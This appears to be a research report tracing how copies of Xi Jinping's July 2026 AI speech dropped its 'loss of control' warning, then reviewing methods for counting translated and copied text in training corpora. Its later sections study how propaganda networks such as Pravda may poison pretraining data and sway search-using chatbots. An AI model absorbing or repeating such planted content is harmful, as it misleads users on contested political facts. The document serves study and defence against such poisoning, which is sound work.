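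The ministry's summary contains nothing from this paragraph. It describes an AI weather-warning system that China will help 30 countries use, then moves directly to China's readiness to be "more open".

Editors made the cut in Chinese, before anyone translated the text. On July 18 the overseas edition of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the full speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), on the same page as the end of a news report about it. The full speech includes 失控 ("loss of control"), but the news report leaves out the paragraph at the same point as the ministry's English version. In a statement also on that page, the conference chair asks leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and fit them with guardrails, but does not use 失控 either.

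Webull's text follows the Chinese news report, not the speech. Webull's text and the report both lack, for example, Xi's call for "extensive international cooperation" just before the passage on helping the Global South. Both also lack the word "should" in the sentence on national security, so the translation software did not drop it. The ministry's translators put it back. The report also lacks the warning, so even a flawless translation of the whole report would have left it out. Webull's text would have left it out anyway, because it stops after the last of Xi's four main points.

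The ministry's summary still calls for keeping AI "always under human control", but it loses more than this suggests, because the phrase is not new. Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023. The calls for laws and risk monitoring were not new either. Xi had made similar ones to the Politburo in 2025, according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

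In DigiChina's forum of five specialists, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the explicit phrase Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She notes that he had raised the subject in January, but about future technologies in general. Chinese guidance had already named the risk in TC260's framework of September 2025. A reader of the summary could therefore still learn elsewhere that the risk is on the official agenda, but would not learn that Xi himself had raised it in public.

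Ordinary shortening is enough to explain why the ministry's summary lacks the phrase, and nothing suggests that the ministry meant to hide it. The summary also leaves out the steam engine, the founding of AI research at Dartmouth and a comparison of AI to a fine horse. Xinhua published the full English text the same afternoon.

### What the phrase may signal

Specialists differ over the meaning of 失控 and its likely effect on policy. In the July version of its memo, MIRI introduces the quotation by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is one reasonable interpretation. Sheehan finds the phrase a striking way to close a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign business, but cautions that Xi does not always use it to mean humans losing control, as it has also referred to AI-run industrial systems going wrong.

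Arcesati takes a middle position. In DigiChina, she says the phrase probably means AI systems that misbehave. But she sees no clear sign yet that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, which is whether an AI system's goals match what people intend. She finds a possible hint of this worry in the words "inherent and secondary risks", since "inherent" could cover flaws in a model's design.

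The other four contributors do not discuss the phrase, though two of them draw conclusions from the risk passages as a whole. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects tighter regulation, starting with more testing of models before release. Her firm had noticed a change of tone before the conference. Its *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a July 8 speech in which Xi called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".

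The strongest evidence against expecting much comes from people who attended the conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that loss of control is largely absent from Chinese AI companies' priorities, though some safety institutions are paying it more attention. He writes that regulators still focus on information security and politically sensitive content, and he thinks proposals for cooperation on loss of control are unlikely to get far. In the same collection, Paul Triolo quotes a leading safety researcher's quip that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

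These accounts can be reconciled. Graylin describes what companies and regulators were doing in July, and a leader's phrase may take months to affect their work. Sheehan explains one way it could do so: officials and researchers who can tie a project to Xi's words have a better chance of getting it approved or funded. An answer key can therefore list as settled that Xi called for measures against 失控 on July 17, 2026. It should list as disputed whether he meant AI escaping human control, and should not treat the speech as evidence that a policy has changed.

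### Where the copies appeared

Short English reports came out before any of the longer texts. At 11:47 the central government's website posted Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) followed at 12:22. Its four paragraphs contain only the questions Xi had asked about thinking machines, security, ethics and inequality. The Henan provincial government's site has almost the same four paragraphs under the same headline, but credits China Daily (2026). The business news site Yicai (2026) names Xinhua under its headline, but lists itself as the source and replaces Xinhua's name with its own at the start of the text.

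The next day, the state newspaper Global Times released a commentary, *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), through PR Newswire, a paid distribution service. The Australian news agency AAP posted it on a press release page, with a notice that AAP had no part in writing it.

| Publisher | Kind of site | What it published | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| National People's Congress | Chinese legislature | Full official English | Yes |
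| Yunnan foreign affairs office | Provincial government | Full Chinese and English | Yes |
| Sheehan | Blog | Full official English, with 29 notes | Yes |
| Chinese Consulate General in Chicago | Consulate | Ministry's summary | No |
| Henan government | Provincial government | Short item on the four questions | No |
| Yicai | Business news | Short item on the four questions | No |
| Webull | Trading platform | Part of the Chinese news report, in English | No |
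| AAP | News agency's press release page | Global Times commentary | No |

The type of site does not reliably show whether it has the full speech. One provincial government published the whole text, but another published only four paragraphs. The full text is also on a personal blog, though a Chinese consulate's site lacks it.

### Sorting the differences

Most of the differences are cases of wrong content, including Webull's mistranslations and the official English version's loss of "equal weight" and "reliable". The warning missing from the ministry's summary is also wrong content, although every sentence in the summary is an acceptable translation. Checking the summary line by line would not reveal the omission, so a researcher has to start from the full speech and look for what is missing.

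Copying distorts how much weight each version of the speech gets in a corpus. Webull prints its whole text twice on one page. Near-duplicate removal compares separate documents, so it would not by itself delete the second printing. It would probably merge the ministry's summary with the Chicago consulate's almost identical copy. The summary and the full speech share many sentences but differ enough that both would probably remain in a corpus, one with the warning and one without. Eight pages found in a search cannot show whether shortened versions outnumber full ones across the web, which would require a count of a whole corpus.

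Attribution is unclear in two of the versions. The short Xinhua item circulates under three publishers' names, so a reader could mistake one report for three independent ones. The last paragraph of the Global Times commentary opens with Xi's sentence calling AI "an invaluable asset" and closes with his hope that AI will become "a mighty force", but it doesn't put either in quotation marks or attribute them to him. In the speech, that hope comes directly after the passage on loss of control, which the commentary leaves out.

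### A procedure for other texts

Xi's speech is an unusually easy case. The government published a complete official translation within hours, and specialists annotated it within days. One speech also cannot show how often summaries drop warnings about AI, or whether other governments' press offices cut in the same way. Nor does Webull's page say much about machine translation in general, since the page does not identify the software. The same steps would work on other texts, though:

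1. Find the complete text in its original language, and make sure that it is not a news report.
2. Collect the official translation, any official summaries and the copies, and note each one's publisher, time and credited source.
3. Work out which version each copy derives from. Shared omissions are the best clue.
4. Compare the passages on the chosen subject with the original, not with the official translation.
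5. Search every version for the key terms. If one is missing, check whether the cut came before translation.
6. Separate errors and omissions from defensible choices of wording.
7. Record repeated text and lost or altered credits.
8. Enter the original words in the answer key, and mark any dispute about their meaning.

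## Measuring how much of a training corpus is translated or copied

To find out whether shortened versions of Xi's speech outnumber complete ones, someone would have to count both across a whole corpus, which holds billions of documents whose origin nobody recorded. Researchers have worked around this problem by looking for sentences that exist in many languages, signs of translation software in the text, or wording that matches a known source.

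None of the studies in this section measured AI policy text in a corpus. They cover other material, including the web in general, pages in Yiddish, European legislation and Chinese political news. The closest is the dataset of AI policies by Le and colleagues, which stores machine translations separately from the official texts, but it is one team's collection, not a training corpus.

### Sentences that exist in many languages

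Translating an article into thirty languages costs almost nothing with software but a lot with human translators, so a sentence that appears in many languages is more likely to have been machine-translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) counted such sentences on a very large scale in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*.

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. Its builders had converted every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two sentences in different languages as translations if their embeddings were close enough. Thompson and colleagues then joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, they would combine "hello"–"hola" and "hello"–"olá" into one group of three languages. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90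 languages, sorted into 2.2 billion groups.

Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. That figure excludes web sentences with no translation. In the crawls behind ccMatrix, 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had a counterpart in any other language. Languages with less text depended more on mass translation. The average group covered 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

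The evidence that software translated these sentences is indirect. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions with CometQE, a program that estimates translation quality. The average score fell from 74.5 points for sentences that existed in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. From Chinese into English it fell further, from 75.4 to 66.6. They concluded that machine translation had produced most of the large groups of translations, but the method cannot establish this for any single sentence. Their corpus, ccMatrix, dates from 2021, so it includes nothing translated by recent language models.

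The team hired professional linguists to sort 10,000 English sentences by topic, to see what kind of text gets translated so widely. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences in two-language groups and 40.1% in groups of eight or more. Law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%, and news from 12.2% to 9.5%. Thompson and colleagues then searched online for 100 of the widely translated conversation and opinion sentences. Most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no sign of being a translation. The team concluded that publishers were producing such articles in English and translating them into other languages, probably for advertising revenue.

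This makes the paper weak evidence about other countries' policy texts being translated into English. The translation it found is mainly out of English, and government text becomes rarer as the number of languages a text appears in grows. The method would also classify policy texts poorly. If an aggregator translated the imagined ministry's statement only into English, its sentences would fall in two-language groups, where nothing marks them as machine-translated. A speech carefully translated into eight languages by a foreign ministry's own staff would fall in the group most suspected of being machine-translated.

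Counting the language editions of a whole website gives firmer results, at least for a small language. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a corpus of 101 languages from Common Crawl. They searched the addresses of all 143,708 pages for codes such as "yi.", which suggest that a page is one of several language editions. A sample of 50 suspect sites had an average of 25 language editions each, while genuine Yiddish sites averaged fewer than one besides Yiddish. Most of the pages they sampled and read came from gambling, gaming, pornography and content-farm sites. They also counted words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, which machine translation into Yiddish tends to replace with Germanic ones. These words made up 10.2% of the vocabulary they checked on known Yiddish sites and 3.6% on the suspect pages.

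Katz and colleagues concluded that at least 29.8% of the pages were machine-translated. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which software had mistaken for Yiddish, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. These figures do not apply to English or Chinese, which have far more original text. The method would also be hard to apply to policy documents. Katz and colleagues note that it can wrongly flag government portals, which legitimately publish in many languages. Such errors hardly mattered among Yiddish gambling pages, but government portals would be central to a study of AI policy.

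Another option is to have people read a random sample, as Oepen and colleagues did for HPLT 3.0, inspecting an average of 348 documents per language. They put the share of "unnatural" text at 24–30% in Czech, 13–23% in Japanese and 10–21% in French, well above the figures for Chinese and English. However, that label also covers text that wasn't machine-translated, and it misses machine translation that reads smoothly.

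Readers may not be able to spot smooth translations. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers judged whether a human or a machine had translated a literary excerpt. They were right in 34 of 60 cases, which is no better than chance. One reader took French sentence structure in a human translation of a French book as a sign of machine translation. Policy prose may be easier or harder to judge than fiction. A random sample also contains little of it. If one document in 10,000 concerned AI policy, a sample of 348 would have about a 3% chance of including any.

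The problem does not arise when whoever makes a translation labels it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus of machine-translated English web text in which every translation is linked to its source. The corpus is similar to the one in the first section. Developers who use it know exactly how much machine translation they are adding, but aggregators and content farms provide no such links.

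### Signs of machine translation in the text

A detector that needs only the English text could, in principle, catch the aggregator's page that a count of languages misses. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether language models can work as such detectors. They took French, Spanish and German sentences from European Union legislation that professional translators had put into English, and had seven systems translate the same sentences. They then showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 single English sentences without the originals, and asked whether a human or a machine had translated each one. Newer models have since replaced all three.

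GPT-5 caught 20% of the machine translations and wrongly flagged 26% of the human ones. In a sample of 300 machine translations and 700 human translations, it would flag 60 of the machine translations and 182 of the human ones. Those 242 flags would cover 24% of the sample, but only a quarter of them would be right, compared with 30% if sentences were flagged at random.

The total of 24% is misleadingly close to the true 30%. GPT-5 would flag 26% of a sample with no machine translation and 20% of a sample that was all machine translation, so it would produce fewer flags as the share of machine translation rose. Whatever the mix in the sample, a detector does better than chance only if it flags a higher share of machine translations than of human ones.

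The table applies the same calculation to other results from the study. XLM-R and mDeBERTa are small language models that Yemanberhan and colleagues trained for this task on 110,000 examples. Their rows show results on passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences.

| Detector and text | Machine translations caught | Human translations wrongly flagged | Total flagged if 30% is machine-translated | Share of flags that are right |
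|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English legislation | 16% | 32% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5, English legislation | 20% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4, English legislation | 23% | 26% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-5, Spanish legislation | 57% | 14% | 27% | 64% |
| XLM-R, English legislation | 58% | 26% | 36% | 49% |
| mDeBERTa, English legislation | 90% | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| XLM-R, English medical text | 97% | 25% | 46% | 63% |

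The trained classifiers are much better, but a researcher who simply counted mDeBERTa's flags would report 47% where the truth was 30%. Known error rates make it possible to correct the count. If *f* is the share of text flagged, *c* the share of machine translations caught and *a* the share of human translations wrongly flagged, the true share of machine translation is

p = (f − a) / (c − a).

For mDeBERTa on legislation, this gives (0.470 − 0.286) / (0.900 − 0.286), or 30%, as it should. The formula is useless for GPT-5 on English legislation because *c* and *a* differ by only six percentage points. An error of one percentage point in the share of texts flagged would move the estimate by about 17 percentage points.

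The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same in the new corpus, but they varied in the study. mDeBERTa detected 94% of the legislative translations by the four systems that had supplied its training examples, but 85% of those by three systems that had not. On medical passages, it wrongly flagged 33% of the human translations. Applying the legislative error rates to a medical corpus with no machine translation would give an estimate of 7% machine translation. On single medical sentences, mDeBERTa wrongly flagged 63% of the human translations.

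Language models detect clumsy translations more easily. When Yemanberhan and colleagues gave the three large models a few labelled examples, the models caught about 45% of the lowest-quality translations and only 15–17% of the best. They would therefore be more likely to flag Webull's "100 gardens of civilizations" than its "We jointly oppose", although only the second mistake could mislead a reader about Chinese policy.

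The test also included only translations. English pages about Chinese AI policy include news reports and analyses originally written in English, and the study does not report how often its classifiers would flag those. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) uses a classifier to distinguish original from translated English by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, but it deals with literature. A policy corpus would need a detector that can tell apart original writing, human translation and machine translation. Even then, some texts would fit none of these classes. Sinocism's version of Xi's speech, for example, is a human edit of a translation by Claude, and Yemanberhan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "human" translations in their test may also have started as machine translations.

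### Wording that matches a known source

A researcher who has the source texts can search the corpus for their wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. Their count of such text in a training corpus is the first of six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

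Waight and colleagues compared two collections of source texts with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. The first collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central authorities, and the second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

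The comparison cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the similarity of two documents with sets of sequences *A* and *B* is

cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if its cosine was 0.2 or above. This measure is better at detecting copies on cluttered web pages than *J*, the similarity used in near-duplicate removal. If a site reprints a whole article on a page 25 times as long, among advertisements and other stories, the cosine is 1/√25, or 0.2, so the page counts as a match. *J* would be only 1/25, or 0.04, and the software would treat the page and the article as unrelated. This helps explain how a corpus can still contain many copies after duplicates have been removed.

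To choose the cut-off, two research assistants read pairs of documents with different scores and judged whether one had copied from the other, or both from a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. They also found that most of the matching documents shared only sections with the source, often because a single page combined several unrelated items. Pairs that share only a short quotation would usually fall below the cut-off. For example, if a speech and a commentary on it each have 1,000 sequences and share 100, they score 0.1, so a count like this would miss the commentary.

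More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For soccer and the weather, which Waight and colleagues included for comparison, the rate was close to the overall figure. They also report about 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This overstates the gap, because the matches include copied wording anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia count includes only pages on its own site. When they searched CulturaX for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they matched 0.13% of documents, about a twelfth of the rate for state-coordinated media.

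Waight and colleagues used web addresses to trace 12.2% of the matches to government domains or to sites on a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites. They consider this a minimum because their list is probably incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's portal, as well as a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Together, the ten supplied about 21,000 documents, less than 1% of the matches. Counting only pages from these government and news sites would therefore have missed most of the copied text.

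A page can match a state media article without having been copied from it. Chinese officials and journalists use a lot of standard phrasing, and Waight and colleagues think the spread of this language across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. The true share is probably higher than they measured, though, because their two collections cover only part of what the state scripts or selects. Readers can look through the training-data results on the project website. Later studies in the paper test whether commercial models have memorised such text and whether training on it changes a model's answers.

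The results don't measure how much of the Chinese text on AI risk comes from state-coordinated media, because none of the keywords concerned AI. The team also did the matching in March and April 2024, before TC260 published the first version of its framework. The rate for AI policy could be as low as the rate for soccer or as high as the rate for a political leader, and finding it would require a new count.

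### Retranslated copies

Matching texts by their wording fails when one is a translation of the other. As the first section showed, even two English translations of the same sentence may share no three-word sequence, so near-duplicate removal keeps both.

Suppose five websites each publish an English translation of Xi's whole speech, each made with different software, and all five stay in the corpus. A search for the official English wording would probably miss them, and a search for the Chinese wording certainly would. The researcher would count no copies of the speech instead of five. A search can also miss copies in Chinese, for example if a Chinese site translates an English report of the speech back into Chinese. The counts by Waight and colleagues include only copies whose Chinese wording survived.

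Comparing embeddings instead of words can catch many of these copies, because two sentences with the same meaning should have similar embeddings even in different languages. CCMatrix used this to pair translations. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a method for building training corpora that includes such a step. The method first removes documents with largely the same wording, then groups the rest by meaning. For similarity scores between 0.90 and 1.00, it uses a weighted vote instead of a fixed cut-off to avoid deleting too much.

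Comparing policy texts by meaning is a good way to find copies, but it is risky to delete texts on that basis. "Developers should pause training" and "developers should in principle pause training" probably have very similar embeddings, so software that keeps only one of them may keep the wrong one.

Searching by meaning also takes a lot of checking. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of about 250 gigabytes of training data for reworded copies of test questions, including programming problems. Such copies were sparse and hard to find. Pairs with higher similarity scores were more likely to be true copies, but the score alone was not enough to confirm one. A researcher looking for translations of a speech should therefore treat the closest matches as candidates and have bilingual readers check them.

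*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about whether the five translations should count as five documents or as one. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German with Google's software. For each text and its translation, they computed the adjustment that training on it would make to a model's parameters, then measured how similar the directions of the two adjustments were. In weak models, the adjustments for a text and its translation were sometimes no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts. The similarity between a text and its translation increased as models became more capable.

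In the simplified mathematical model that Kazdan and colleagues propose, *n* different versions of one text provide as much independent training material as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

separate documents. Here ρ is the similarity between the adjustments from two versions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With ρ at 0, the five translations count as five documents. At 0.5 they count as about 1.7, and at 1 they count as one document that the model reads five times. A capable model would thus get little new information from the extra translations, while the speech, or whatever the five translations all leave out of it, would gain weight. Kazdan and colleagues measured general educational text, so applying their result to policy documents is an inference.

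### A protocol for AI policy text

Researchers could combine the three methods to measure how much of the AI policy text in a corpus is translated or copied. Chinese statements on AI risk are a convenient example, since the originals and several copies already appear in earlier sections.

The corpus has to be open to inspection and recent enough to contain the documents. The first requirement excludes the corpora used to train the leading commercial models. HPLT 3.0 draws on crawls up to 2025, so it may include TC260's first framework but cannot include Xi's speech of July 2026. For the speech, a researcher would have to process a newer Common Crawl archive. Working from the archive also makes it possible to count copies before and after near-duplicate removal. The first count shows how often a text is repeated on the web, and the second is closer to what a model would train on.

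The next step is to search for relevant documents. The search terms should include the names of the issuing bodies, Chinese terms such as 失控 ("loss of control"), and each English title in use. A search for "AI Safety Governance Framework" alone would miss pages that use "Security" instead of "Safety". Two people should read a random sample of the results to see how many are about AI policy. They should also read some pages from the same sites that were not in the results, to estimate how many relevant pages the search missed.

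The researcher then needs a list of source texts to compare these documents with. For China, the answer key provides the originals, official translations, official summaries and news reports. For other countries, Le and colleagues' dataset of 1,260 AI policies is a possible starting point, since each entry records a public web address, the issuing authority, the legal status and the date.

Matching by wording should come first, within each language, because it takes little computation and the results are easy to check. The cut-off of 0.2 suited Chinese newspaper articles, and readers would have to test it again on short notices and on English text. Embeddings can then help find translations among the documents that did not match. Comparing single passages is better than comparing whole documents, which might treat the foreign ministry's summary of Xi's speech and the full text as the same.

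Machine-translation detection should come near the end. If a page matches a Chinese original, a bilingual reader can compare the two, which is more informative than guessing from the English alone. For the remaining pages, a trained classifier is the better choice, and it should be given passages rather than single sentences. The researcher should first measure the classifier's error rates on AI policy texts of known origin, including some originally written in English, and then correct the count with the formula above. A current language model might do better than GPT-5 did, but it would have to pass the same test before anyone relied on its labels.

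A more precise estimate requires checking more pages by hand. If 30% of 400 randomly chosen pages are machine translations, the true share is probably between about 25% and 35%. Estimating the share separately for English and Chinese pages with similar precision would require checking about 400 pages in each language.

A single percentage for "copied text" would hide the differences that matter, so the results should keep the three kinds of distortion apart.

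| Figure to report for each policy text | Distortion it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of copies before and after near-duplicate removal | Wrong weight |
| Number of separate translations into the same language | Wrong weight |
| Share of copies that contain the key passage, such as the one on loss of control | Wrong content |
| Share of translations that change its meaning, by human and by machine | Wrong content |
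| Share of copies that name the issuing body | Missing attribution |
| Share of copies on official, news, aggregator and other sites | Missing attribution, if readers cannot tell where the text began |

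## Checking whether spam networks reach training data and search results

Russian and Chinese-linked networks run hundreds of websites that repost state media as propaganda, often in machine translation, and news reports since 2025 have described them as infecting AI. A page can affect a model through training only if the operator publishes it, a crawler saves its text, a developer keeps that text in a training corpus, and the finished model answers some question differently because of it. A large number of pages is evidence only of the first step.

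Reports often conflate these events. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, a short incident note, cites the number of articles that a Russian network published, then states that chatbots' training data contains them. The audit it relies on tested chatbots' answers, not their training data. Much material can be lost between the stages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about one in 18 web pages whose planted comments a crawler had captured would pass a typical set of filters.

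The evidence in this section concerns political propaganda, most of it about the war in Ukraine. None of it concerns AI policy.

### The networks

The Pravda network has drawn the most attention. It has no connection with the Russian news outlets of the same name. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, traces the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Shevchenko was working on a Crimean news aggregator in 2011, and the network's earliest articles date from March 2014. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025, but the sites are still publishing.

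Pravda's sites republish articles from Russian outlets and posts from Telegram channels, which software collects and translates. They contain no original reporting. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages, and lists the five largest sources in March 2026 as TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and refer to regions of Ukraine in their addresses, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Others are in Welsh, Basque or Galician. In such small languages, Pravda could supply a noticeable share of all web pages, as state media do in Uyghur.

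NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, while CheckFirst advertises a complete database of more than 7 million articles published since the network began. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a German AI news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one Pravda site.

In February 2026, Radio Prima, a Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, posted a short article about a phone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was catastrophic. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call and thinks it probably never happened. Twenty Pravda websites and nine Telegram channels spread the story in 11 languages. Near-duplicate removal would leave a copy in each language, so one doubtful page could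 enter a corpus many times.

The intent of Pravda's operators is harder to establish. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that they were targeting language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But the network was reposting news eight years before ChatGPT existed, and the 2025 DFRLab report gives two more ordinary motives, reaching more readers and getting around sanctions, though copies made for either reason can still end up in a training corpus.

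On the Chinese side, Google uses the name Glassbridge for four public relations and newswire companies whose sites pose as independent news outlets. The Record's *Google takes down fake news sites, wire services* reports that Google has blocked more than 1,000 of the sites from Google News and Google Discover since 2022. The sites republish Global Times articles and run pieces on subjects such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, along with filler on topics like the metaverse. Google thought the campaign was probably linked to the Chinese government but could not attribute it to a specific actor.

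Similar sites are common. Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) describes at least 123 that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries. They mixed political articles in with a much larger number of commercial press releases. The firms in Graphika's *Glass Onion* have contracts with organisations linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though Graphika could not tell whether those clients knew the sites were deceptive.

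### From the website to the crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported an audit of Common Crawl for pages from these networks. The audit found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the entire archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Pravda's site has a sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages so that a crawler can fetch them without searching for links. DFRLab thinks that the sitemap and the site's robots.txt file partly explain the increase, and that the domain had also become more valuable to the crawler. The network's move to news-pravda.com in the autumn of 2024 may have contributed too. The crawler was still falling behind, because the number of pages in the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive.

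If a single crawl of about 2 billion pages contained all 40,000 of these pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of any one crawl is probably lower, because the 40,000 is a total across many crawls. But the count covers only English, and DFRLab expects the imbalance to be greater in languages with less text. On a narrow subject, even a few dozen Pravda pages might outnumber everything else.

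Common Crawl archived the pages of Glassbridge's news articles without the article text. The text loads through JavaScript, code that a browser runs after opening a page, and Common Crawl's crawler saves pages without running that code. DFRLab opened several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. Counting web addresses alone would have misclassified these empty pages as propaganda in the crawl. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript, so the crawler saved them in readable form.

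### From the crawl to the corpus

Some developers remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages from HPLT, FineWeb 2, CulturaX and other collections. The team cited DFRLab's Pravda report among its reasons for concern and used blacklists of web domains linked to Russian propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian material, so the team used software to sort it into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords on geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, probably including honest reporting and perhaps Russian statements on military AI.

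Other corpora keep a lot of state-coordinated media, as Waight and colleagues' count in CulturaX showed. DFRLab did not look for Pravda pages in any finished corpus, so its figure of 40,000 shows only what developers could have used. Removing Pravda's domains would also miss Pravda claims repeated on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia pages that cite Pravda articles, and few developers would exclude Wikipedia.

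### What Llama could complete from memory

DFRLab used a memorisation test to check whether any of this text had reached a model. The test gives a model the start of a known text. If the model completes it word for word, the text was probably in its training data. DFRLab tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot and can hide what it has memorised.

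| Text | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| Press release of 2023 from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about its Iraq War documentary | Readable | Completed almost word for word |
| Contact details in announcements by Glassbridge-linked firms | Readable | Phone numbers and addresses reproduced |
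| Articles from Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news articles | Empty pages | Not reproduced |
| Pravda articles | About 40,000 in English by November 2025 | Not tested |

DFRLab could not usefully test Pravda, the best-known network, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

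The two press-release results are strong evidence that Llama's training data included such text, but they don't show which page it came from. DFRLab's illustration of the CGTN release credits PR Newswire, which also carried Global Times' commentary on Xi's speech. Llama may have learned the release there or from any site that reposted it. Similarly, the RT article could have come from RT or from mirrors.

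A failed completion is even harder to interpret. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Meta may have filtered out Reliable Russian News, or Llama may have been trained on each article once and learned some of its claims without being able to reproduce the text. DFRLab cautiously concludes that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee its use in training. It does not report how many articles it tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

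DFRLab also warns that Meta removes duplicates and filters its data before training, that Llama 3.1 was already about two generations old, and that no completion test can reconstruct a training corpus. It still predicts that Pravda's presence in the archive will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not test this. A model that can finish an RT article from its opening sentence may still produce an answer that contradicts the article when asked about its claim.

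### The dispute over Pravda and chatbots

A page can affect a chatbot that searches the web even if the page is not in a crawl archive or training corpus. The best-known evidence of this is a NewsGuard audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories that the network had distributed between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because, alongside the audit, it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

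Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four did both.

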